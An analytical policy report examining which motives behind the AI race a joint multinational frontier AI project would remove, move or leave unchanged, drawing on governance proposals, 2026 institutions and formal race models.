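# Which Drivers of the AI Race a Joint Frontier Project Would and Would Not Remove

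## What is a joint frontier project, and what counts as a driver of the race?

A joint frontier project is a single organisation, owned or overseen by several states, that develops the most capable AI systems of the day, known as frontier systems, in place of its members' separate efforts. No such organisation exists. At the end of 2026, a small number of companies, most of them American or Chinese, compete to build frontier systems, and both governments treat the lead as a matter of national power. People who fear that this competition makes developers rush and neglect safety often propose merging the competitors. The merged project is usually called a "CERN for AI", after the European particle-physics laboratory near Geneva, or an "Intelsat for AGI", after the consortium of states that ran the first worldwide communications satellite network.

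The policy researcher Miles Brundage gives the basic argument in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*. A single project far ahead of everyone else could take its time over safety when it needed to. Small outsiders would also have little reason to cut corners, since they could not catch up even by ignoring safety.

A joint project can slow developers to the extent that they hurry because of each other, but they may also have other reasons to hurry. A company whose investors want their money back would not obviously slow down if a group of governments took it over, and neither would a scientist who thinks that people will die because of each year of delay.

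### Racing and hurrying

Racing means moving faster, or spending less on safety, than a developer would if it had no rival. Racing is hard to measure because nobody can observe what the developer would have done without a rival, but the definition distinguishes two cases that look the same from outside. For example, a company with no rivals might test a new model for six months before release. If it tests for only two months because a competitor is about to launch, the four lost months are due to racing. If it has no competitor and its directors cut testing to two months because the loans on its data centres are falling due, the public faces the same risk, but the company is not racing.

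A driver is any motive or pressure that makes a developer or a state hurry. Seven are worth testing against a merger. States fear that a rival state will get ahead. Companies want profit, and want it sooner if the market is winner-take-all, meaning that whoever arrives first gets nearly the whole reward. Governments want military advantage and prestige, and because AI is dual use, a civilian advance can also be a military one. Teams within one organisation compete for computing time and credit. Researchers have personal ambitions, including priority, which is recognition for being the first to make a discovery. Some people hurry out of ideology, a conviction about what AI is for or who ought to control it.

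A useful test is to ask what would still make a developer hurry if it were the only one left in the world. The fear of being overtaken would disappear, but investors' desire for a return, curiosity, and the belief that delay causes deaths would remain.

This test gives a mixed result for most of the seven drivers. The profit motive includes the fear of losing customers, which requires a competitor, and the cost of delaying a return on money already spent, which does not. The argument that democracies must get there first requires a rival, while the argument that AI will cure diseases does not. Military advantage requires an adversary, though the adversary need not be an AI developer. Rivalry between teams also requires a rival, but that rival may well be in the same organization, and merging several companies would bring more such rivals together.

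### What a merger can do to a driver

A merger can remove a driver of the race. If two companies each shorten their tests because the other might launch first, combining them into one organisation removes that reason for shortening tests.

A joint project can weaken a driver without removing it. If a developer outside the project trails it by two years, the project's staff still have a competitor to worry about, but less urgently. The worry becomes more urgent again if the gap closes.

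A joint project can move a driver of the race, so that it reappears between other parties, such as member states or teams. For example, two governments may stop fearing each other's laboratories but begin to quarrel over whose territory should hold the joint data centres. They then worry about relative gains, meaning what each state gains compared with its partners, rather than absolute gains.

A joint project can also leave a driver unchanged. For example, a scientist who works late because she expects AI to cure cancer will work just as late for a treaty organisation.

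A driver that has only moved is easy to mistake for one that has been removed, because in both cases an outsider sees a single laboratory and no competing launches. Whether a driver is removed also depends on who joins. A merger that ends the fear between Washington and London does little to reduce the fear between Washington and Beijing if China stays out.

### Intelsat for AGI

In January 2026, the philosopher William MacAskill published an unusually concrete design in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, with a draft treaty attached. He presents it as work in progress and expects many of the specifics to be wrong. He sets a high bar for artificial general intelligence (AGI), defining it as AI that can do essentially all economically useful human tasks more cheaply than people can.

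Nine states would found the organisation. Five are the members of the Five Eyes intelligence-sharing alliance (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand). The other four, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, are included because the supply of advanced chips depends on them. MacAskill leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make China more likely to join. He also leaves out China because he presumes the United States would refuse it as a founder, but he would invite it to join as an ordinary member.

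Votes would be proportional to equity, except that companies would get none. The United States would hold 52 per cent of the equity and the eight other founders 15 per cent between them. Another 10 per cent would go to countries "in good standing", roughly those that agree not to train frontier models of their own. Later members, including large companies, could buy the remaining 23 per cent. Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions would need two thirds. These include the choice of contractor, the limits on what values the AI is trained to follow, and when to deploy a model or release its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).

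In MacAskill's summary of the plan, major decisions also need the agreement of two thirds of the founding members, or six of the nine. The draft treaty lacks this condition, which could matter. If companies bought the whole 23 per cent, only 77 per cent of the equity would carry votes, and the United States' 52 per cent would make up 67.5 per cent of the voting shares. If the required two-thirds majority of equity were counted over voting shares alone, the United States could then pass major decisions by itself. The other members could not pass one without the United States in any case.

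The organisation would contract AI development out to one or more companies (MacAskill suggests Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind) and pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen. Members would fund it in proportion to their equity. Half the computing capacity would be in the United States and half in other founding states, with kill switches that the leaders of every founding state could use. If the technology allows it, each founder would also hold part of the encrypted weights, and decrypting them would require the agreement of two thirds of the founders. MacAskill proposes these precautions because the United States might otherwise seize the data centres once AGI existed. They in effect guard against a moved driver, since suspicion between states would have shifted from rival laboratories to the shared one.

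The draft treaty is milder than his summary, which describes a ban on all frontier training outside the project. A member could train a model with more than 10²⁷ FLOP (a count of the arithmetic operations in training) if the organisation approved and could check that the model would not meaningfully automate AI research. Non-members that kept to the limit and attacked no member would get access to the project's models, a share of the profits and a promise that nobody would use AI against their sovereignty. Other non-members would lose all AI-related trade.

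MacAskill accepts that the larger training runs would bring AGI sooner. He would "gladly trade" that for a developer with enough of a lead to stop and start at will. Speed in the early years is therefore part of the plan, which matters to anyone who supports a joint project because it sounds slow.

### Other designs

Brundage's CERN for AI is a civilian project and is more loosely defined. A small but growing coalition of companies and countries would start with secure chips and data centres and joint safety research, then scale AI well beyond human level, and finally distribute smaller versions of the result around the world. He says his definition leaves open, among other things, how far the project would replace existing developers rather than work beside them. Most of its effect on the race depends on that choice, because a laboratory that worked beside OpenAI and DeepSeek would leave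 them as separate developers.

RAND's *Assessing the Value of a CERN-Like Multinational Research Organization for AI* (2025) found numerous overlapping and competing descriptions of a CERN for AI and sorted them into five concepts. It proposes comparing the five with Porter's five forces, a business strategy tool for assessing how much pressure an organisation faces from rivals, newcomers, substitutes, suppliers and customers. The tool suits a laboratory that must compete for chips and staff, but there would be much less for it to measure in one that had absorbed its competitors, because two of the five pressures, those from rivals and newcomers, would be nearly gone.

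Some proposals that invoke CERN would add a competitor to the race. The International Center for Future Generations' *CERN for AI* calls for €30–35 billion over three years to give Europe computing power that matches its competitors', and one of its aims is for Europe to build its own frontier models. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) proposes that "bridge powers", countries other than the United States and China, pool their efforts, and it cites CERN and the aircraft maker Airbus as precedents. MacAskill lists a similar programme, an "Airbus for AGI", among the threats other democracies could use to bargain their way into an American-led project.

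A US-only project would bring the American effort under one government. It could end the commercial rivalry among American companies, but it would leave the fear between states unchanged or make it worse. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, describes advocates of a US-only project as picturing a contest with a matching Chinese project. Forethought's comparison favours the multi-state version because it would constrain any single country more and because pooled resources might give it a larger lead. However, a multi-state project would also have more bureaucracy and more parties who could leak secrets.

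In Bostrom's own proposal, one or several companies would develop AGI under the rules of a host government, with no merger of states. People, funds and governments anywhere, including those of rival powers, could buy shares, perhaps up to a limit of 20 per cent per country. He regards this as close to present arrangements, which is much of its appeal. A Chinese fund that owned part of an American AGI company would profit from the company's success, and Bostrom thinks this might, on the margin, make rivals less willing to run a risky race. He does not claim that it would end commercial pressure, and he concedes that where several companies remain, one may refuse to build a harmful product and another may build it instead. In the single-company variant, the chosen firm could buy up its competitors, which would merge companies with shareholders rather than national programmes.

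| Proposal | Who belongs | Frontier training outside | Who pays | Armed forces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelsat for AGI (Forethought) | Nine founding states; other states and large companies may buy in | Members need approval above 10²⁷ FLOP; non-members lose trade if they exceed it without permission | Members, in proportion to equity | No rule in the draft treaty |
| CERN for AI (Brundage) | A growing coalition of countries and companies | Left open | Countries and companies pool resources | Civilian uses only |
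| US-only project | The United States | Continues abroad | The US government | Under the same government as the project |
| Open global investment (Bostrom) | Shareholders worldwide | Continues if there are several companies; the host state may hinder competitors if there is one | Investors, with possible subsidies | The company chooses its customers; the host state can block sales |

The last column has the least detail. MacAskill's treaty would commit the organisation to "safe, secure and beneficial" AGI and would protect countries in good standing from attacks on their sovereignty. But it has no provision on whether a member's army may use the models, which would matter to a state that joined for military reasons.

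### What exists at the end of 2026

Most of the institutions governments have built around AI have nothing to do with developing it jointly. On 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries signed an agreement to found the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which has China's backing and will have its headquarters in Shanghai. According to the Financial Express, it will work on development strategies, governance rules and technical standards, and its founders include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia and Pakistan. The American counterpart, Pax Silica, deals with the supply of minerals, energy, chips and data centres, and its members include Japan, South Korea, Australia and India. Kazakhstan belongs to both, which may become difficult because Washington was preparing in August to tell dozens of countries that they could not take part in both. Neither body would train a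 model, and if anything they extend the competition to third countries.

American and Chinese officials held a first AI dialogue in September 2026 (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). At their summit in Washington later that week, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed on a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Trump's preferred term for AI) and a channel for communicating about incidents. The White House did not define an incident (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, wrote that such talks must not "drift toward global governance", which seems to rule out a joint project with China while his view prevails.

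The two sides expected the next round in November, around the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. Beforehand, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of sharing testing methods and of a direct alert channel, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Few results are known. Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails", but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) gives no details of what they would be or when negotiations would start. Bessent said the two leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions, but no written statement from the talks included that agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Neither article mentions a separate session of the dialogue. Bessent added that the understanding did not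 affect the competition for AI supremacy, in which he wanted American laboratories to keep their lead, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Four days earlier, the US Commerce Department had tightened China's access to advanced chips.

In September the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). Such a body would inspect developers without merging them.

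The nearest thing to a joint project is the European Future AI Initiative, which France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland, Finland and Luxembourg launched in Paris on 2 December 2026. Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* reports that a consortium of states will own a non-profit laboratory, which will hire its own researchers and work on models of the physical world, learning methods and simulation. The French presidency puts the resources of the first phase at more than €1 billion. Private partners have committed €800 million of this over five years, partly in computing time and engineering help. The seven states are also considering a contribution of 100 million hours of graphics-processor time a year, equivalent to about 11,400 processors running continuously.

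Several states will own the laboratory. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports that it will work on frontier models and is due to start operating in the second quarter of 2027. It is still not a joint frontier project, because the plan does not replace the members' existing developers, and one of its aims is to reduce reliance on American and Chinese suppliers. The laboratory is also small, with first-phase resources roughly a thirtieth of what the International Center for Future Generations proposed for a European laboratory with competitive computing power.

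## What do formal race models predict when rival developers merge?

Nobody can yet observe how a merger would affect the pace of AI development. The nearest substitute is a formal race model. The modeler specifies what each rival gains from speed and from safety, works out what each would choose, and then changes the number of rivals. Merging developers lowers that number, to one if they all merge.

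The prediction for a lone developer depends heavily on whether arriving earlier is worth anything in the model apart from beating a rival.

### A race in which safety costs only the chance of winning

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents a model that later papers on AI races regularly cite. In it, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn uniformly at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). A team's score is c − s, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works safely with probability s. Otherwise it causes a disaster that wipes out everyone's gains.

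In the model by Armstrong and his co-authors, a team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe success at 1 − e, where e is enmity, or how much the team dislikes that last outcome. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The paper mentions teams that would prefer a disaster to a rival's victory but does not analyse them.

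If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, all teams choose the same safety level s, and each wins with probability 1/n. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning is worth s and losing is worth s(1 − e), a difference of se, so the expected gain is εse/μ. But the team also raises the chance of disaster by ε in the cases where it would have won anyway, an expected loss of ε/n. In equilibrium, where no team can gain by changing its own choice, the gain and loss are equal, so s = μ/(en), or full safety if that number is above 1. More teams and more enmity both lower s.

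The result depends on what teams know about each other's capabilities. If each team knows only its own capability, strong teams take precautions and weak teams take risks. If every capability is public, the strongest team always wins, but it has to limit its own safety so that the runner-up will not try to overtake. Suppose the leader has a capability lead of Δ and a safety level of s, and enmity between the teams is e. The runner-up can win only by dropping its safety below s − Δ, which would give it a payoff of at most s − Δ, while staying behind gives it s(1 − e). It stays behind as long as s is no more than Δ/e. With a lead of 0.3, the leader can set its safety as high as 0.3 if enmity is 1, or 0.6 if enmity is 0.5.

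For μ = 2, the formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Five | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Two | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| One | None to speak of | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In this model, teams are safest when they know neither their own capabilities nor their rivals', because a team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has an added reason to take risks. Armstrong and colleagues recommend merging because it reduces the number of teams and can also reduce enmity between them. Partial mergers can be an exception. When teams know only their own capabilities and skill matters much more than risk-taking, having more teams can be safer because the winner is less likely to be a weak team that took risks.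 With μ = 5 and enmity at 0.5, merging five teams into two would raise the probability of disaster from 1.3 to 3 per cent.

Rivals can also lower enmity without merging. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, model a pledge by every firm to give part of any enormous profit to good causes. The winner then keeps less, so the other firms mind losing less. If firms valued the donations as highly as their own profits, pledging half the prize would halve effective enmity. For five teams without information, that would cut the probability of disaster in the table from 60 to 20 per cent. The pledge would have no effect if firms did not value the donations at all. MacAskill's offer of a profit share to non-members that keep to his compute limit could work similarly, by making it less painful to stay out of the race.

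### Why the lone team is perfectly safe

A lone team always wins, so its expected utility is s, and it chooses s = 1. The formula s = μ/(en) does not apply to a single team, because a team that is certain to win cannot raise its chance of winning.

This follows from the assumption that safety precautions only reduce a team's chance of winning. A successful AI is worth 1 whether it arrives next year or in thirty years, and precautions cost no money. Suppose instead that full safety would delay the prize enough to destroy 80 per cent of its value, and that partial safety would destroy proportionately less. A lone team would then choose the safety level s that maximises s(1 − 0.8s), which is 0.625. It would accept a 37.5 per cent chance of disaster even with no rival.

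### The hurdle for one more month of delay

Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) includes a loss from delay, which makes its model more useful for judging a merger. The race covers a "takeoff period", from an AI that automates machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each of N labs picks a constant share of its computing power for capability research. A larger share ends the period sooner but leaves less time for safety knowledge to build up.

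In the model, danger is a hazard, the monthly rate at which a catastrophe would occur. Part of it comes from using a capable AI system, and part from training a stronger one whose properties nobody knows yet. Safety knowledge reduces both parts. If labs go slower, they reach each level of capability with more of this knowledge, but they also spend more months there. With Gan's numbers, the benefit of the extra knowledge outweighs the added months of exposure.

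Each lab maximises

exp(−H) × exp(−rT) × (Πp + B)

H is the total hazard from all the labs over the period, so the first factor is the probability of no catastrophe. T is the number of months until the lab arrives and r is its monthly discount rate, so the second factor shrinks the reward for every month of waiting. B is what each lab is worth if it survives, Π is the prize for commercial leadership, and p is the lab's probability of winning that prize. Each month of lead over a rival multiplies the lab's odds against that rival by exp(κ). The prize is a lottery when κ is zero, and the market is winner-take-all when κ is very large.

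Gan calls the amount by which a month of delay by every lab would lower the accumulated hazard the "value of a month", V. A lab that delays alone lowers the hazard by only V/N, because its own work causes only one Nth of it. It pays r for the wait and also gives up some of its chance at the prize. When N labs are level, a month's lead changes p by κ(N−1)/N². Multiplying this by the prize and dividing by the lab's expected stake, Π/N + B, gives a loss of κ(N−1)π/N, where π is the prize's share of the industry's total value. The lab therefore accepts the month only if V/N is at least r + κ(N−1)π/N. Multiplying through by N gives the condition

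V ≥ Nr + κ(N−1)π

The right-hand side is the hurdle, which has three parts: r from discounting, (N−1)r from the hazard externality (the danger the lab ignores because it falls on others), and κ(N−1)π from the contest for the prize.

Gan's main case has three labs, a discount rate of 0.25 per cent a month (3 per cent a year), κ of 0.075 and a prize worth half the industry's value. Each month, discounting contributes 0.25 per cent, the hazard externality 0.5 per cent and the contest 7.5 per cent, for a total of about 8.3 per cent. At that κ, a lab a year ahead of two rivals who are level with each other would win the prize 55 per cent of the time.

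At the speed these labs choose, the chance of avoiding a catastrophe is 25 per cent. One more month of delay by all three would raise it to about 27 per cent. No lab delays for that month alone, because doing so would bring only a third of the benefit in exchange for a loss of about 2.75 per cent of its payoff, almost all of it from a lower chance of winning.

### From three labs to two, and to one

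Gan compares the racing labs with labs under a "common rule", a single research share that binds all of them and maximises their joint payoff. His calculations give these results:

| Case | Hurdle (% a month) | Computing power for capability research | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four labs | 10.6 | 95% (the maximum) | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three labs | 8.3 | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
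| Two labs | 5.0 | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three labs, prize unrelated to speed | 0.75 | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.25 | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Setting N = 1 in the hurdle makes N − 1 zero, which removes the contest and the hazard externality and leaves only r. A lone developer has no rival to take the prize from and bears all the hazard included in the model. It would therefore face the same 0.25 per cent hurdle as labs under a common rule, and would also take 69 months.

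A merger that leaves two competing labs does much less. The hurdle falls from 8.3 to 5.0 per cent, and a catastrophe remains more likely than not. In the model, this case is closest to a joint project that absorbs the American companies but leaves one equally strong Chinese developer outside. A slow project alongside unmerged rivals would also do little. If only one of three labs adopted the common rule's pace, the others would cut their research share only from 50 to 35 per cent, and the risk would fall to 57 per cent. That fall is 27 per cent of the reduction that a rule binding all three would achieve. A safety agreement that lets each company set its own speed, such as the White House Accord of September 2026, does not change the hurdle.

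A research share as low as 0.06 per cent works in the model because computing power doubles every six months whatever the labs do, and so grows nearly 3,000-fold in 69 months. Few governments would pay for so much idle computing power. If the common rule may delay arrival by at most 12 months, the best achievable outcome is a 30-month takeoff with a 47 per cent probability of catastrophe. A merged project whose members would tolerate only a year's delay would have the same limit.

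Pooling the merged labs' machines does not change this result. Gan's equations depend on the research share multiplied by total computing power, so a lone lab with three times the machines would devote a third as large a share to research and arrive on the same date. In Gan's model, a single developer would have no reason to use MacAskill's larger training runs to arrive sooner unless it lost more than 3 per cent a year by waiting.

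### Publishing every finding at once

The labs could reach the common rule's pace without merging if each published its capability findings immediately and completely, which Gan calls open source in its ideal form. All labs would then work from one shared frontier. Extra research by one lab would bring every lab's arrival forward by the same amount, so no lab could get ahead and the contest would disappear.

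The hazard externality would disappear too. When labs have separate frontiers, a lab that speeds up gets the whole benefit of its own earlier arrival but bears only one Nth of the added hazard. When they share a frontier, one lab's extra research changes both the common arrival date and the hazard that lab bears by only one Nth as much as the same effort by every lab would. Because the benefit and the hazard shrink in the same proportion, the lab weighs them as a single owner would, and the hurdle falls to r.

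In practice, companies publish after a delay that gives them a lead, and they keep some research private. Published findings also reach foreign rivals, an effect Gan leaves out. A group of states could therefore find open publication harder to accept than a merger with secure data centres, even though the two have the same effect in the model.

### How much weight the numbers can bear

Gan assumed, rather than measured, that racing labs spend half their computing power on capability research. He took the 18 months and the 75 per cent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes AI forecasts. He then chose κ so that three profit-maximising labs would choose to spend that half. The contest's 7.5 points are therefore whatever discounting and the hazard externality do not explain. If real labs race partly for prestige or out of conviction, the 7.5 points include the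 effect of those motives, and the model treats a merger as removing them too. This is probably the most serious problem with using the model to predict the effects of a merger.

The split between the contest and the hazard externality also depends on the order in which they are removed and on the assumed probability of catastrophe. Removing the contest first closes 91 per cent of the gap in catastrophe probability between racing and the common rule. Removing it after the externality closes only 39 per cent, because a lab that ignores two thirds of the hazard responds three times as strongly to any private gain from speed, including the prize. The average of the two orders is 65 per cent. If the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 25 per cent instead of 75, the average falls to 44 per cent and the hazard externality accounts for more of the gap than the contest.

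For a full merger, the size of the gap matters more than how it is split, since a merger removes both parts. The gap is 69 percentage points when full-speed risk is 75 per cent and 21 points when it is 25 per cent. Below about 12 per cent the calibration breaks down, because discounting and the hazard externality would push labs past the assumed 50 per cent even without the contest. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with median estimates of 5 to 10 per cent. Those estimates are not conditional on a full-speed takeoff, so his figure should be higher, though it is unclear by how much.

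The benefit of going slowly depends on safety research making progress in the meantime. In the calibration, half of the baseline progress accumulates with time and needs no dedicated computing power. Without any safety learning, a month of delay has negative value because it only prolongs exposure, so neither racing labs nor a lone developer would slow down. Raising every rival lab's safety share from 5 to 25 per cent lowers the racing risk from 75 to 54 per cent, but the labs partly offset the gain by raising their research share from 50 to 75 per cent.

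Gan also leaves out losses to anyone other than the labs, and the benefits to customers of getting AI earlier. The common rule maximises the labs' joint payoff, so its 6 per cent is a risk that their owners would accept, set without considering people who own no shares. With the omitted losses and benefits included, the socially best pace could be slower or faster. Merging private companies would remove the hazard they impose on each other but not the one they impose on the public. A project owned by states would presumably consider its member states' citizens, though it might still ignore everyone else.

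Gan assumes that three frontiers at a given pace are together as dangerous as one. He also tries giving each frontier a fixed hazard. The incentive to race then need not rise with the number of labs, but total risk still rises in his calculations for one to five labs.

### Would fewer rivals always mean a slower race?

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about the number of competitors through a different mechanism. In its model, firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety, and splitting a fixed pool among more firms shifts more of it towards speed. Below a critical number of firms, they expect to gain from achieving AGI; above it, they expect AGI to do them more harm than good, but they race anyway. Dziuda explains in an article by the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that a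 catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had stayed in the market, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

The effect of extra resources depends on the same critical number. They always speed up arrival, but when there are few firms they can also make it safer, because each firm has room to spend on both speed and safety. This supports MacAskill's proposal to combine one developer with much larger budgets. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that consolidation improves welfare in some environments, though not necessarily in all. They also find a possible role for a cautious public project that competes with private firms, because its caution could lead those firms to slow down too. A civilian CERN for AI working beside existing developers may therefore have some effect on the race. Gan's calculations give less reason for optimism, since in his main case rivals do not respond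 to a small act of restraint and respond only partly to a large one.

Rivals may also slow down without merging. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any moment, from a complete pause to full speed. A safety threshold, representing the state of safety research, rises at a constant rate slower than full speed. Whenever the more advanced firm is above the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Each firm's profits rise with its own capability and fall, by a smaller amount, with its rival's.

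If the disaster risk is low, both firms go at full speed in equilibrium. If it is high, they pace themselves. Two firms that are level race up to the threshold and then advance with it, while a firm that is ahead pauses at a distance it chooses until its rival or the threshold catches up. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome is possible, depending on what each firm expects the other to do. A merger would determine which outcome occurs, but so would a credible agreement.

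At low levels of risk, a merger might change nothing. Suppose that when two level firms advance together at full speed, each firm's profits grow by 4 per cent a year. If safety advances at half of full speed, pacing gives growth of 2 per cent. A single owner choosing between these paths would go at full speed unless the risk of disaster on that path were equivalent to at least 2 per cent a year. Fudenberg and Koh count only lost profits as the cost of a disaster, and they note that firms that cared about losses to society would find pacing easier to sustain.

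In *Racing to the Precipice*, each team chooses once, and knowing that a rival is close gives it a reason to gamble. Information about rivals has the opposite effect in this model because each firm can respond to what the other does, so seeing the other's progress lets it punish a secret sprint. When new capabilities stay hidden for a while, a firm can build a larger lead before its rival reacts, and pacing is harder to sustain. Repeated interaction seems closer to AI development, where companies release models every few months and can adjust to each other. If so, verified openness about unreleased models would achieve some of what a merger achieves.

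A merger could even hasten deployment. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that first-mover advantages lead competitors to deploy too early, and that this is more likely the more similar their technologies are. But it also finds cases in which firms wait so that they can free-ride on what rivals learn from experiments. A single owner would have no rivals to learn from, and so would lose that reason to wait.

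### Evolutionary models and the 2026 experiment

These models assume that developers calculate well. Han and colleagues instead let developers copy strategies that have worked well for others. In *To regulate or not* (2019), a race takes a set number of development rounds. Safe developers pay a cost in every round and move at speed 1, while unsafe developers avoid this cost and move faster. Unsafe developers also risk a setback, which falls only on themselves. With no hazard externality, any recklessness in this model comes from the contest and the cost of being safe.

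That cost would remain after a merger. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) sets out the rules for two or more companies, which share a benefit of 4 in each round according to speed, with safe companies paying 1. If the rule is extended to a single company, it earns 3 per round by being safe and 4 by being unsafe, so being unsafe still earns more in each round. The final prize of 100 makes safety the better choice overall. Over the expected nine rounds, safe play earns a total of 127. Unsafe play earns 136 but carries a chance of losing everything, and even if that chance is only 10 per cent, its expected value is about 122. A lone developer would therefore play safe for a prize this large, but not for a small one.

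Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) put people into such a race in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, published in July. Participants played in pairs, and each chose Safe or Unsafe in every round. Safe moved a player one step and Unsafe one and a half. Each player earned 1 per round if both chose Safe and 2 if both chose Unsafe. If their choices differed, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each round. Whoever was ahead at the end won the prize, but might then lose everything in a setback. The probability of the setback was the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

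The data did not support the preregistered hypotheses. Participants chose no more safely when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. In a later exploratory analysis of 2,888 decisions by 338 people, the clearest pattern was imitation. The odds that a player would choose Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just done so.

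The effect of race position, which gives the study its title, is weaker. When both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, each step a player was ahead lowered their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter, so players who were behind chose Unsafe more often. That estimate has a p-value of 0.048 in a model that includes the player's first move and 0.113 without it. For players who had just chosen Unsafe, the effect of a lead disappeared or slightly reversed. The finding came from an unplanned search and needs a planned replication before anyone relies on it.

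Even a solid replication would provide little evidence about mergers, because the experiment varied the risk but gave every participant exactly one rival, leaving no lone players for comparison. The researchers interpreted the results with an evolutionary model of four strategies. When the maximum risk was 10 per cent, the most successful strategy was always choosing Unsafe. At 60 per cent it was starting Unsafe and then copying the opponent, and at 90 per cent it was starting Safe and then copying. However, the version of the model that best fitted the data had so much random behaviour that success hardly affected which strategies spread.

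Pham and her co-authors had language models play the same game in groups of two to five. Unsafe play did not rise or fall steadily with group size, and the pattern differed between models. Some models recalled the rules correctly but lost track of the state of the race, so this is very weak evidence about how companies would behave.

### One payoff for each developer

All these models give each developer a single payoff and a single decision, so a merger only reduces N, the number of developers. When N reaches 1, competition ends by construction. The models therefore leave out conflict within a merged project such as MacAskill's, which would have nine founding states, at least one contractor, and thousands of employees who want different things.

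The hurdle can still show where such motives would enter. N in Gan's formula counts parties that choose their own pace and gain from getting ahead, so a treaty lowers N only if its members no longer fit that description. If each member's share of the profits or control depended on its own scientists' contribution, members would have a reason to push their parts of the work forward. The contest term would then return, with states in place of companies, even if states cared only about their absolute gains. Competition between teams for computing time could have the same effect, since a team that skipped a test to finish first would bear only a small part of the danger.

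Researchers who want credit for being first also have a personal reason to finish early, which does not appear in company accounts. Convictions about AI's benefits can raise the discount rate itself. Suppose the directors of the world's only lab believed that each month of delay would lose 1 per cent of everything AI could achieve, because people would die waiting for its cures. Their hurdle would be 1 per cent a month, four times that of Gan's common rule. On Gan's numbers, they would accept a probability of catastrophe above 12 per cent, a higher probability than three separate labs would accept if the prize did not depend on speed.

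## Which motives drive the present competition, and how strong is the evidence?

How much a merger would slow developers depends on how much commercial rivalry speeds them up now. Gan infers the effect of rivalry only by ruling out other causes.

Nobody can observe motives directly, so the evidence is what people in companies and governments say in public, what a few of them wrote in private, and what they do when moving fast has serious drawbacks. A public statement mainly shows which reasons the speaker expects an audience to accept, and it is more credible when it harms the speaker's interests. Behaviour is harder to fake, but profit, fear of China and the wish for glory can all lead a company to release a model in May instead of August.

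### What executives and employees say

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive called for a slower race. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He adds that not building AI would either deprive people of these benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian powers. He concedes that commercial incentives can spur a "race to the bottom" that makes the dangers worse.

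That concession is the strongest evidence in the essay because Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, and investors do not usually like to hear that the pursuit of returns makes a product more dangerous. Hope for cures and resistance to dictators are flattering motives, so they might appear in such an essay whether or not they moved its author. But the concession is about the industry as a whole, and Amodei says that Anthropic itself has tried to put prudence before profit.

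Amodei (2026) goes a little further in a second essay two months later, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, where he accepts that a leading company "accelerates the field" even if it leads in order to set a good example. He calls Anthropic's strategy a "race to the top", in which competitors copy its safety practices, and says it works best when Anthropic is in the lead. The commentator Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that this gives other companies a reason to race towards superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) as well as a reason to copy good practices. Since Amodei says the strategy also works, less powerfully, from second place, Zvi thinks the added benefit of leading does not justify the extra speed.

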